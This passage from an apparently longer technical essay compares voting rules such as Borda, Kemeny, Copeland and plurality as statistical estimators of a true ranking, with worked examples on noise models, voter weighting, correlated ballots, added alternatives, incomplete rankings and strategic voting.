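Caragiannis and colleagues asked how many voters a rule needs to recover the complete true ranking of m alternatives with probability 1 − δ. Their main result covers rules, such as Copeland and Kemeny, that return the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majority results form one. For these rules, the number of voters grows only logarithmically in m/δ, and no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Kemeny with random tie-breaking needs the fewest voters of any rule.

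The proof bounds the chance that any pair comes out wrong. A true ranking orders every pair correctly on a ballot with probability of at least p, so for each pair the chance of a wrong or tied majority is at most exp(−n(2p − 1)²/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that

n ≥ 2 · ln(m(m − 1)/(2δ)) / (2p − 1)²

voters are enough. At p = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, that is about 420 voters for ten alternatives and 660 for a hundred. (The paper's own formula gives about 116 voters for ten alternatives, which can't be right, since with 116 voters even a single neighboring pair comes out wrong or tied 1.8 percent of the time. It applies a bound for votes counted as 0 or 1 to margins, where they count as −1 or +1. The logarithmic growth is unaffected.)

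Plurality needs exponentially many voters for the same task, because it cannot separate the two worst alternatives until somebody ranks one of them first. With 50 alternatives and p = 0.6, it needs at least 35 million voters for a 75 percent chance of getting the whole ranking right. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that Borda needs no more than a number of voters proportional to m² · ln(m/δ). The true requirement is probably much lower, because their proof allows for voters misplacing an alternative by the full length of the ballot, which rarely happens when p is fixed.

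Plurality's problem with the bottom of the ranking doesn't affect the winner. In the same example with 50 alternatives, the best gets a third of the first-place votes and the second-best gets two ninths, so plurality needs about 240 voters to have a 99 percent chance of electing the best. Adding more alternatives hardly changes that number, because they get few first-place votes. Caragiannis and colleagues cite earlier work by Chierichetti and Kleinberg suggesting that plurality is not far from optimal for choosing a single winner.

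### The efficiency of scoring rules when each ballot says little

When ballots are nearly random, a scoring rule's efficiency is the squared correlation between its scores and the optimal ones. So far that figure has compared only leads over the average of the other alternatives. Under noisy orders with many voters, it also compares the chances of electing the best one. To see this, let ε = 1 − γ be small, and write c = (m + 1)/2 for the middle place. The alternative in place r of the true ranking lands in place k of a ballot with probability

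(1/m) · (1 + 2ε(r − c)(k − c)/(m − 1)),

apart from terms of order ε². This follows from counting how many pairs involving that alternative are misordered on average when it lands in place k.

Take any scores w₁, ..., wₘ, shifted so that they average zero, and let b be the Borda scores. Multiplying the scores by these probabilities and adding up gives an alternative's expected score per ballot, which is proportional to

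ε · (c − r) · Cov(w, b).

Whatever the scores are, the expected lead depends on the true place r only through the factor c − r. Changing from Borda to another rule therefore multiplies every expected lead by the same number.

The random part of the scores also has the same form under every rule. On a nearly random ballot, each alternative's score has variance Var(w), and the scores of any two alternatives have correlation −1/(m − 1). When there are many ballots, the totals are approximately normal, by the same central limit argument that *Optimal Voting* applies to the number of voters who put each alternative in each place. If we divide the totals by their standard deviation, the only remaining difference between two rules is the size of the leads. So n voters under the scores w have the same chance of electing the best alternative as ρ²n voters under Borda, where

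ρ² = Cov(w, b)² / (Var(w) · Var(b))

is the squared correlation.

For k-approval, Cov(w, b) = k(m − k)/(2m), Var(w) = k(m − k)/m² and Var(b) = (m² − 1)/12. Therefore

ρ² = 3k(m − k)/(m² − 1),

which gives the familiar 3/(m + 1) for plurality.

| Rule, with 10 alternatives | Efficiency | Voters needed for each Borda voter |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 27% | 3.7 |
| 2-approval | 48% | 2.1 |
| 3-approval | 64% | 1.6 |
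| 5-approval | 76% | 1.3 |
| Veto (9-approval) | 27% | 3.7 |

Plurality gets steadily worse as alternatives are added, and with 50 of them it needs 17 times as many voters as Borda. Approving half the list needs at most about a third more voters than Borda.

The formula passes some easy checks. With two alternatives, plurality and Borda are both majority rule, and 3/(m + 1) equals 1, as it should. The formula also makes approving k alternatives as efficient as approving m − k, which must be true because reversing every ballot and the true ranking leaves the noisy orders model unchanged. Dropping the approximation in ε is a harder check and also requires a comparison with majority contests.

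### Majority contests win in the long run

Suppose we know the complete true ranking except for the order of the top two alternatives, a and b. The only useful information left in the ballots is then the vote between a and b, in which each voter is right with probability p, and we can't do better than to follow the majority. A neutral rule lacks this extra information, so it fails at least as often as a majority vote on a single pair. At p = 0.6, no neutral rule can reach a 99 percent success rate with fewer than about 130 voters.

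Copeland, maximin and Kemeny come close to this limit in large electorates. They can fail only if the best alternative loses or ties a majority contest, and with enough voters nearly all the remaining risk comes from its closest rival. For a fixed p, their failure rates therefore fall as fast as possible. Borda's failure rate falls more slowly if there are more than two alternatives. Borda gives more weight to a ballot that ranks a and b far apart, but under noisy orders that distance adds no evidence about which of the two is better once we know the rest of the true ranking.

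Comparing the speeds at which the failure rates shrink tells us how many voters a rule needs when we want a success rate close to 100 percent. The following figures for ten alternatives come from the exact distribution of the places of the two best:

| p | Borda voters for each Copeland, maximin or Kemeny voter | Plurality voters for each Copeland, maximin or Kemeny voter |
|---|---|---|
| close to 1/2 | 1.36 | 5.0 |
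| 0.51 | 1.37 | 4.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.41 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.48 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.2 |

In the top row, plurality needs 5.0/1.36, or 3.7, times as many voters as Borda, which agrees with the efficiency formula. The ratio falls to 3.1 at p = 0.51 and 1.9 at p = 0.55, and at p = 0.7 plurality needs fewer voters than Borda. With ten alternatives, p = 0.55 is not a weak signal, because the best alternative gets 21 percent of first places, compared with 10 percent if voters were guessing. The factor of 3.7 is therefore right for voters who are close to guessing, but it overstates plurality's disadvantage for more accurate voters in large electorates.

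For m alternatives and p close to 1/2, Borda needs 3m/(2(m + 1)) times as many voters as the majority-based rules, which is never more than 1.5 times. Borda still did best in simulations where success rates were far below 100 percent, because the more distant rivals matter too when success is less certain, and Borda is better at ruling them out. With ten alternatives and weak signals, the best alternative's expected lead over its closest rival, measured in standard deviations, is 14 percent smaller under Borda than in a majority contest. Its lead over the next rival is 3 percent larger, and its lead over the worst alternative is 22 percent larger.

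By a rough calculation that adds up the risks from all nine rivals, majority contests overtake Borda at the point where Borda succeeds about two times in three. At p = 0.505, reaching that point takes around 5,000 voters, and the simulated elections at this p had only 100. So Borda is better when there are too few voters to make success likely, and majority contests are better when there are enough to make it nearly certain.

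### Noise models that defeat one family of rules

Caragiannis and colleagues' convergence results for distance-based models hold however quickly or slowly votes become rarer with distance from the true ranking. All positional scoring rules and all majority-consistent rules recover the complete ranking in the limit if the distance is the number of misordered pairs, the sum of the absolute rank differences, or the largest rank difference.

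For other distances, each family of rules has an exact condition for settling on the true ranking. Both conditions concern the rankings within a given radius of the true one. Majority-consistent rules all settle on the true ranking if, for every pair of alternatives and every radius, at least half of these rankings order the pair correctly. Positional rules all do so if, for every pair and every j, the better alternative is among the top j in at least as many of these rankings as the worse one at every radius, and in strictly more at some radius. If a family's condition fails, some rule in that family never settles on the true ranking under some noise model.

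These theorems are about recovering the whole ranking, and a rule that fails to do that can still find the best alternative. With three alternatives, if the distance counts misplaced items or swaps of any two items, plurality can't order the second- and third-best because they are ranked first equally often. It still elects the best alternative, which is ranked first most often.

The two families can also elect different winners however large the electorate. In an example from the same paper, four of eleven voters submit abc, two bac, three bca and two cab. Majorities put a above b and both above c. But b has more first places than a, by five to four, and more places in the top two, by nine to eight, so every positional rule that gives more points for higher places elects b. If a large electorate votes in these proportions, adding voters only makes each rule more likely to elect the same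 winner as in the example.

According to later work by the same three authors, the rule that returns the ranking submitted by the most voters avoids such failures for every distance. But ten alternatives have 3.6 million possible rankings, so unless the voters are very accurate, a moderately sized electorate may not submit any ranking twice.

### Counting wins without a noise model

Shah and Wainwright (2018), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, dropped the noise model almost entirely. Each pair of alternatives has some unknown probability that one beats the other, and these probabilities can be anything. The data are independent comparisons, and the method counts how many each alternative wins, which is the Borda count if every pair is compared equally often. (The 2015 version of the paper calls this "Copeland counting", but it isn't Copeland's rule, which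 counts majority contests rather than single comparisons.)

They define the best alternative as the one with the highest average win rate, meaning the highest probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the list. How hard it is to find depends on the gap between its win rate and that of the runner-up. If each pair is compared N times, counting wins fails with probability of at most m^(−14) whenever

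gap ≥ 8 · √(ln m / (mN)).

If the constant 8 is replaced by 1/7, no method can guarantee a failure rate below 1/7, even when the data are known to come from a Bradley-Terry model. Counting wins is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

That constant is large. With ten alternatives and a gap of 0.05, the guarantee starts at about 5,900 comparisons per pair, while the impossibility result applies only below two. The theorem shows that no method's requirement grows more slowly than Borda's, but it can't show whether Borda needs 36 percent more voters than some other rule.

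It also doesn't apply directly to ranked ballots, because the comparisons on one ballot aren't independent. A judge who overlooks the merits of a good design puts it below many others, so a ranking of ten designs can carry much less information than 45 independent comparisons. Borda still converges as long as the voters are independent. If the best alternative's expected Borda lead over a rival is g points per ballot, the rival ties or beats it with probability at most exp(−ng²/(2(m − 1)²)).

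Later papers extend these results to other kinds of data. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) covers rankings of several alternatives at a time and tightens the error bound for pairwise comparisons. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) proves that a version of Borda for choices from a set has optimal sample complexity in a broad class of models where voters perceive quality with random errors. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), each voter compares only a few pairs. More comparisons per voter improve the paper's error bound for Borda scores up to a point, after which only more voters improve it.

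Shah and Wainwright also tested counting wins on answers from 64 online workers, who were asked which of two images showed fewer cells. The test used 23 images with known cell counts, and about 10 percent of the answers were wrong. Counting wins put fewer images in the wrong half of the list than an algorithm built for the Bradley-Terry model did. This is better evidence than their simulations with a cyclic outlier, an item that beats the top quarter of the list and loses to everything else. In those simulations, the algorithm often failed and counting wins always succeeded, but success meant finding the items with the highest average win rates, which is what counting wins estimates.

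### When the highest average belongs to the wrong alternative

In many models, the alternative with the highest average win rate is also the best one. This holds whenever a better alternative is at least as likely as a worse one to beat any third alternative. Models of noisy orders, the Bradley-Terry model and models that add identically distributed errors to true quality all meet this condition. Without it, a worse alternative can have the highest average win rate even if every comparison is more likely to be right than wrong.

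Suppose that the true ranking of three designs is abc, and that a has an unusual structure. Each judge independently has a 55 percent chance of understanding it and voting abc. The others take it for a failure and vote bca. The pairwise probabilities are then:

| | over a | over b | over c | Expected Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| b | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| c | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

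Design a beats each rival more than half the time, and the correct ranking is the most common vote. But Borda prefers b, because the judges who misunderstand a drop it by two places, while those who understand it put it only one place above b. Borda elects a only if more than two thirds of the judges vote abc. More judges therefore make Borda worse and the majority-based rules better:

| Judges | Borda elects a | Copeland, maximin and Kemeny elect a |
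|---|---|---|
| 11 | 19% | 63% |
| 101 | 0.8% | 84% |
| 1,001 | almost never | 99.9% |

Plurality does as well as the majority-based rules here. Borda fails because errors about a, though too rare to change any majority, are large when they happen and all favor b.

The right standard depends on what "best" means. If the alternatives are chess programs that will play random opponents from the list, the average win rate is the goal, and b is the right choice. If a laboratory wants the design that folds best, the average win rate is only a proxy, which works well when a better design does better against every alternative but works badly in this example. The ballots alone can't show whether a is best, since they would look the same if b were best and 55 percent of judges overrated a.

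Researchers who study "dueling bandits", where an algorithm chooses which pair to compare next, often try to find the Condorcet winner instead. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, and shows that comparisons between other alternatives can save many samples. In the example above, comparing c with b is the quickest way to eliminate c, because c loses to b every time but to a only 55 percent of the time.

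*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) chooses a rule from the data by splitting the voters at random into two halves and picking the rule whose rankings from the two halves agree best. On votes generated from known noise models, this usually led to the most likely ranking under the true model. But a rule can give consistent rankings that are wrong. With 1,001 judges in the example above, Borda returns bac from both halves almost every time, while Copeland puts b on top in about one in eighty halves. The method would therefore choose Borda, even though Borda elects the wrong design.

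### If the goal is the voters' welfare

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, also study very large electorates, but they define the best alternative as the one with the highest average utility. Each voter has a personal utility between 0 and 1 for every alternative. Voters rank by the Plackett-Luce model, and a parameter β of at least 1 measures how closely their rankings follow their own utilities. A rule's distortion is the best alternative's average utility divided by the winner's average utility, in the worst case over all distributions of utilities.

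Borda and Copeland have the same upper bound,

β · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many alternatives there are. At β = 5 this is about 5.1, so the winner always has at least a fifth or so of the best possible average utility. The bound is nearly tight for both rules when β is large. Plurality can do much worse, because many similar alternatives can split the first places. With 100 alternatives and β = 5, its distortion can reach about 49.

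These losses don't disappear as the electorate grows, because they come from differences between voters rather than from random error. If all voters had the same utilities, Borda, Copeland and plurality would all converge on the best alternative and the distortion would be 1. But suppose β is 10, 43 percent of voters value b at 1 and a at 0, and the other 57 percent value a at 0.2 and b at 0. Slightly more than half of the ballots then put a above b, so with only these two alternatives every rule in this comparison elects a in a large electorate, even though its average utility is 0.11, compared with 0.43 for b. The rankings don't show how weak the larger group's preference for a is.

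## Unequal voters, shared errors, extra alternatives and incomplete rankings

Suppose one of three judges is a specialist who orders a pair of designs correctly with probability 0.8, while the other two do so with probability 0.55. The specialist submits abc and the others submit bca. Borda elects b, which has five points against two each for a and c. But under noisy orders, a has a 66 percent chance of being the best design and b only 29 percent. The plain count goes wrong because it gives the specialist's ballot no extra weight.

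### Weighting voters by competence

Give each voter i a separate noise parameter γᵢ = 1 − εᵢ, and let dᵢ(R) be the number of pairs that i orders differently from the true ranking R. The probability of the ballots given R is then proportional to the product of the γᵢ^dᵢ(R), which is 1 − Σ εᵢ · dᵢ(R) to first order. By the same averaging as in the high-noise proof, the mean of dᵢ over the rankings that start with a is a constant minus Bᵢ(a), the Borda points that i gives to a. When all the γᵢ are close enough to 1, the most likely best alternative is therefore the one with the highest value of

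Σ (1 − γᵢ) · Bᵢ(a).

In the model with one good design, the weights are exact at every noise level. Each voter multiplies the likelihood of a by (1/γᵢ)^Bᵢ(a), and taking logarithms gives the score

Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) · Bᵢ(a).

For the three judges, the scores are as follows:

| Weights | Specialist | Each other judge | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 − γ | 0.75 | 0.18 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 0.36 |
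| log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.39 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 2.19 | 0.40 |

Both weighted counts elect a, but the first does so only narrowly, because a judge with p = 0.8 is far from the high-noise limit. With a fourth design, the two counts can disagree. If the specialist submits abcd and the others submit bcda, the weights 1 − γ elect b and the logarithmic weights elect a. Under noisy orders, a is about twice as likely as b to be the best, so the logarithmic weights are right. Near p = 1/2, it doesn't matter which weights we use, since both are about 4(p − 1/2). A voter who guesses gets no weight, and one who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight.

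These rules give up anonymity, the principle that it shouldn't matter who cast which ballot. Pivato proved that any anonymous scoring rule can be justified by a model in which all voters share the same error model. If we know that they don't, we have no statistical reason to count their ballots equally.

Usually we don't know who the specialists are. If every voter's accuracy is an independent draw from the same distribution, each has the same expected weight before the vote, and the plain Borda count is still optimal under high noise, though it is less efficient than a count that uses the true weights. Suppose ε is three times as large for half of the voters as for the other half. Equal weights are then 80 percent as efficient as the optimal ones, which is like throwing away a fifth of the ballots.

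The ballots can help identify the specialists, because accurate voters tend to agree with each other. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) mentions a method that weights each vote by its average closeness to the others. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (2020) simulates four experts and 40 non-experts who share one true ranking. Its method separates the two groups, aggregates the experts' rankings first, and uses all the ballots only to fill the remaining places. The paper finds that this method works better than Borda for this kind of population.

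Both methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Voters who copy each other also agree, so both methods give them extra weight, although they should get less.

### Why correlated ballots count for less

Suppose that nine judges work independently, and four submit abc, two acb, two bac and one bca. Six more judges all read the same faulty laboratory report and copy its ranking, bca. The six copies contain no more information than the report does, so they should count as one ballot. If we count them separately, the Borda winner changes:

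| The six copies count as | Borda points for a, b, c | Probability that a is best at p = 0.55 | Probability that b is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ballot | 14, 12, 4 | 56% | 38% |
| Six ballots | 14, 22, 9 | 24% | 71% |

The probabilities assume that the report is as reliable as a single judge. Counting the copies six times elects the wrong design and makes us much more confident in b than we should be in a.

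Voters seldom copy a ballot outright, but they often share sources. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations* (2023) gives the example of estimates from the same technique with different settings or data. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' errors in how many more points they give a than b. The variance of a's total lead is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent voters, while the expected lead is the same. So n correlated voters are worth about

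n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, nineteen judges are worth about seven, and no electorate, however large, is worth more than ten.

The same formula gives an approximate weight for a bloc. Among the nine independent judges, a leads b by four points, and each full vote for bca gives b two points more than a. The bloc should therefore change the result only if it is worth more than two independent voters, which for six members requires a correlation below 0.4. But we need to know who belongs to the bloc, and we can't determine this from the rankings alone, since independent judges can also submit the same ballot.

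If all voters rely on a single source, their collective decision can be no more accurate than that source. Suppose every voter has read the same report, which ranks three designs with p = 0.6, and knows nothing else. The report puts the best design first with probability 0.47, so no voting rule can pick the best design more than 47 percent of the time. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Dietrich and List (2004) with proving that even a very large electorate is no more reliable than the small set of sources its members use.

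### What is proved for three or more alternatives

Most work on correlated votes concerns yes-or-no questions. Pivato's theorem covers more than two alternatives and a large class of rules, including Borda, plurality, Kemeny and the rules that elect the Condorcet winner. For Borda, it needs two main conditions. Each voter must, in expectation, give the true best alternative more points than any other, by some minimum amount, and the average covariance between different voters' errors must go to zero as the electorate grows. Borda then finds the best alternative with probability tending to 1.

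The second condition comes from the variance of the average vote, which is

(average variance)/n + (1 − 1/n) · (average covariance).

Adding voters removes the first term, since Borda points are bounded. The second term disappears only if the covariance does.

In a social network where people's errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts, the average covariance vanishes as the electorate grows if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the electorate, even if a few people have very many contacts. But if everyone is in touch with a fixed tenth of the electorate, the average covariance may not vanish. Errors in opposite directions cancel, and Pivato uses this to argue for exposing voters to opposing opinions.

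The theorem describes the limit of many voters and doesn't compare rules for a given number of voters. It also doesn't guarantee that Borda finds the best alternative when the first condition fails. In the earlier example where 45 percent of judges mistake an unusual design for a failure, the wrong design has the higher expected Borda score, so adding independent judges makes Borda more likely to choose it.

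*Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) shows how the same problem can arise from normal errors. In its model, each conversation between two voters produces a noisy estimate of each alternative's quality, and voters rank the alternatives by a weighted average of the estimates from their own conversations. If the noise has the same variance for every alternative, Borda and the majority-based rules studied, such as Copeland and Kemeny, recover the true ranking in the limit on any network. The proof requires that no voter relies too heavily on one conversation. If the variances differ, the majority-based rules still succeed, but Borda can fail.

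That failure can also occur with independent voters, so it doesn't depend on the network. Suppose that the true qualities are 0.2 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c. Voters' impressions of a have a standard deviation of 2, and those of b and c only 0.1. Then a beats b on 54 percent of ballots and c on 73 percent, which gives it 1.27 expected Borda points. b beats a on 46 percent of ballots and c on almost every ballot, which gives it 1.46. A large electorate therefore elects b under Borda and a under Copeland.

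On some networks, no reasonable anonymous rule works. If everyone copies one central person's initial opinion, nearly all ballots are the same and may be wrong. Someone who knew the network could use the central person's final ballot instead, because that person has heard from everyone else.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) studies approval ballots with any finite number of alternatives, where an opinion leader influences voters of unequal competence. These results give conditions under which a rule converges on the truth. They don't show that the plain Borda count is the best way to use correlated ballots, and in the case of the bloc of six judges it isn't.

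### Young's six alternatives

An example of Young's has 100 voters and six alternatives. The table gives each alternative's Borda score and its margin over each of the others, with a minus sign for a defeat:

| | Borda score | Margin over a | Over b | Over c | Over d | Over e | Over f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 285 | – | 2 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| b | 283 | −2 | – | 36 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
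| c | 289 | −8 | −36 | – | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| d | 221 | −16 | −12 | −40 | – | −18 | 28 |
| e | 215 | −20 | −4 | −32 | 18 | – | −32 |
| f | 207 | −24 | −16 | −50 | −28 | 32 | – |

Each of a, b and c beats each of d, e and f, so the last three look inferior. If we remove them, the Borda scores are 105 for a, 117 for b and 78 for c, so b wins. If we keep them, c wins, although it loses to both a and b. The Condorcet winner is a in either case.

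The objection is that d, e and f have no chance of being chosen and so shouldn't affect the choice between b and c. Kenneth Arrow formalized this idea as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that how a group orders two alternatives depend only on how its members order those two. Maskin (2022), in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, replies that this condition is too strict because, although it prevents vote-splitting, it also rules out using information about how strongly voters prefer one alternative to another. Maskin defends Borda with a weaker condition.

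That reply is about preferences. In statistical terms, comparisons with d, e and f are evidence about quality. If c is the best design, we would expect it to beat weak designs by wide margins, and it beats these three by 40, 32 and 50 votes. Under high noise, a vote for c over d supports c being best as much as a vote for c over b does.

We can check how far this goes by computing the exact probabilities under noisy orders:

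| p | a is best | b is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| 0.51 | 35% | 43% | 16% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 45% | under 0.1% |

The extra comparisons are evidence for c. At p = 0.51, the same formula gives c a probability of 16 percent with them and 10 percent with only the votes on a, b and c. But Borda gives them too much weight as evidence against b, because votes for c over d, e and f also fit rankings that put b first and c not far behind. The Borda winner c is the right choice only up to a p of about 0.5014, where it hardly matters which of the three we build. For most of the range from there to about 0.536 the right choice is b, and above that it is a.

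Under a different noise model, where the log-odds of a correct comparison grow in proportion to the distance between two designs, Borda is exactly optimal, and c is the design most likely to be best at every noise level. So the dispute over Young's example is partly empirical. Someone who wants to elect c needs to believe either that the votes are extremely noisy or that wide gaps in quality are much easier to see than narrow ones.

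The strict form of Arrow's condition is a poor test for a statistical rule, though. As the example with Condorcet's sixty voters showed, comparisons with a third alternative can be relevant even if nobody would choose it.

### Near-duplicates and padded lists

The statistical reply fails when the extra comparisons contain no new information. Suppose six of ten judges prefer a to b and four prefer b to a. The Borda scores are 6 for a and 4 for b, so a wins. Someone then adds b′, a copy of b with one obvious defect. Every judge ranks it directly below b, so the ballots become six abb′ and four bb′a. The scores are now 12 for a, 14 for b and 4 for b′, so b wins.

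The votes involving b′ add no information about a or b. Everyone ranks b over b′ because b′ has an obvious defect, and the votes between a and b′ repeat those between a and b. The noisy orders model gets this wrong too if we apply it mechanically. At p = 0.53 it makes b more likely than a to be the best, because it treats all three contests as separate comparisons of equal difficulty. If we require b′ to come directly below b, only the true rankings abb′ and bb′a remain. They have 8 and 12 disagreements with the ballots, so a is more likely to be best at every p.

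A supporter of b could exploit this. With k such copies on the list, a scores 6(k + 1) and b scores 10k + 4, so one copy is enough to put b ahead, and each further copy widens the gap by four points. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) gives the general version, which is that any alternative can be made the Borda winner by adding enough suitable inferior ones, unless all voters prefer some other alternative to it. Nehring accepts that an added alternative can be informative, but objects that Borda reacts just as strongly when it isn't.

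Nehring's remedy keeps the sum of pairwise margins but weights each opponent by its share of first places. In the example with b′, nobody ranks the copy first, so it gets zero weight and a wins again. He designed the rule to measure how well a choice satisfies preferences, and doesn't derive it from a noise model. If the weak designs on a list are real rivals that judges assessed separately, giving them zero weight discards evidence.

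More simply, a laboratory can merge near-duplicate designs before the vote and limit how many variants each player may submit. After the vote, it can remove suspicious designs and recount. If the winner stays the same, the laboratory doesn't need to decide whether those designs were relevant.

### Wins minus losses

No judge can rank thousands of designs, and some pairs get compared more often than others. The high-noise theorem of Procaccia and colleagues assumes that every pair is compared the same number of times, n, so the score has to change when those numbers differ.

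Let W(a) and L(a) be the numbers of comparisons that a wins and loses, and let T be the total number of comparisons. Every true ranking that starts with a disagrees with the L(a) votes against a. On average it also disagrees with half of the comparisons that don't involve a, and there are T − W(a) − L(a) of those. So

average number of disagreements = L(a) + (T − W(a) − L(a))/2 = T/2 − (W(a) − L(a))/2.

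When noise is high, the alternative most likely to be best is therefore the one with the largest value of wins minus losses. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, W(a) + L(a) is the same for all alternatives, so this rule is again the Borda count.

Here is a case where it makes a difference:

| Design | Wins | Losses | Win rate | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | 9 | 55% | 2 |
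| b | 7 | 1 | 88% | 6 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Ranking by wins puts a first because it has had more comparisons. Ranking by win rate puts c first on the basis of a single vote. Ranking by wins minus losses puts b first, because an alternative scores well on this measure by having both a good record and enough comparisons to make that record meaningful.

Procaccia and colleagues suggest that their model also covers voters who each rank a random selection of the alternatives. That is correct if the selections happen to cover all pairs equally. Otherwise, the optimal choice under high noise again depends on wins minus losses.

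A short ballot can mean two things. Suppose a judge lists three of ten designs. If the judge looked at only those three, the ballot contains three comparisons, and the listed designs get 2, 0 and −2 points while the rest get 0. If the judge looked at all ten and listed the best three, each listed design has also beaten the seven others, so the listed designs get 9, 7 and 5 points and the rest get −3 each. Third place lowers a design's score in the first case but raises it in the second, so the ballot should include a place to record which designs the judge considered.

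On the usual Borda scale, the top-three ballot gives 9, 8 and 7 points to the listed designs and 3 to each of the others, which is the average of the points for the seven places the judge left open. Giving unlisted designs zero points penalizes them too much.

Xia and Conitzer's theorem that Borda is the only neutral rule of its kind also allows for missing comparisons. For incomplete data it leads to a family of rules, in which each win, loss and missing comparison has a fixed number of points. We can work out the points from the model with one good design. If the chance that a judge compares two designs doesn't depend on their quality, the log-likelihood of a being the good design is, apart from a constant,

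W(a) · log(2p) + L(a) · log(2(1 − p)).

Missing comparisons get zero points. Near p = 1/2 a win and a loss cancel, so the score is wins minus losses. At higher p a loss subtracts more than a win adds, by a factor of about 1.1 at p = 0.55 and 1.5 at p = 0.7. With complete data this imbalance does not change the result, because each extra win means one fewer loss.

If judges are more likely to look at good designs, missing comparisons get a negative score because being overlooked suggests low quality. In EteRNA, designs with early votes were more visible, so attention partly reflected luck.

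### Prior probabilities

Suppose that, before the vote, the laboratory has reason to think that some designs are more likely than others to be the best. In the model with one good design, we can add this directly to the score:

log(prior probability of a) + B(a) · log(p/(1 − p)).

The prior in effect gives the likelier alternative extra Borda points. If a was twice as likely as b beforehand, it gains 1.7 points on b at p = 0.6, 3.5 points at p = 0.55 and 17 points at p = 0.51. For the nineteen judges, b leads a by one point, so in this model, at p = 0.55, a would overtake b if a's prior probability was more than 1.22 times b's.

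The high-noise theorem depends on the flat prior. Suppose that, before anyone votes, one alternative is even slightly more likely than each of the others to be the best. With a fixed number of voters, once p is close enough to 1/2, that alternative is the optimal choice whatever the ballots are.

A prior can also favor certain orders of the other alternatives, as it does with b′ and its original. The contests between those alternatives then no longer cancel in the high-noise proof, so Borda scores aren't enough even to first order.

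### Strategic votes

Judges who want their own favorite to win may not report their true opinion. Among the nineteen judges, six submit abc, and b beats a by 21 points to 20. If two of the six submit acb instead, b drops to 19 and a wins. This tactic, called burying, works well under Borda because moving a rival to last place can take up to m − 2 points from it without changing the voter's first choice, whereas such changes have no effect under plurality.

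*Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) examines a manipulator among voters whose preferences come from the noisy orders model. Under Borda, the manipulator can bury a candidate whom the others rank highly, which reduces the other voters' welfare when there are few candidates.

The outlook is better if all judges want the best design to win, but they may still have a reason to vote against their own opinion, because a vote matters only when the others are nearly tied, and a near tie is itself information about the designs. According to Pivato, Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that any way of voting that gives the group the highest possible chance of being right is also an equilibrium, meaning that no judge can improve the result by changing their vote alone, even when the judges' information is correlated. However, the best way of voting may not be an honest one, and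 the judges may not find it. In practice, the laboratory's outlook depends on whether the judges have designs of their own in the contest.
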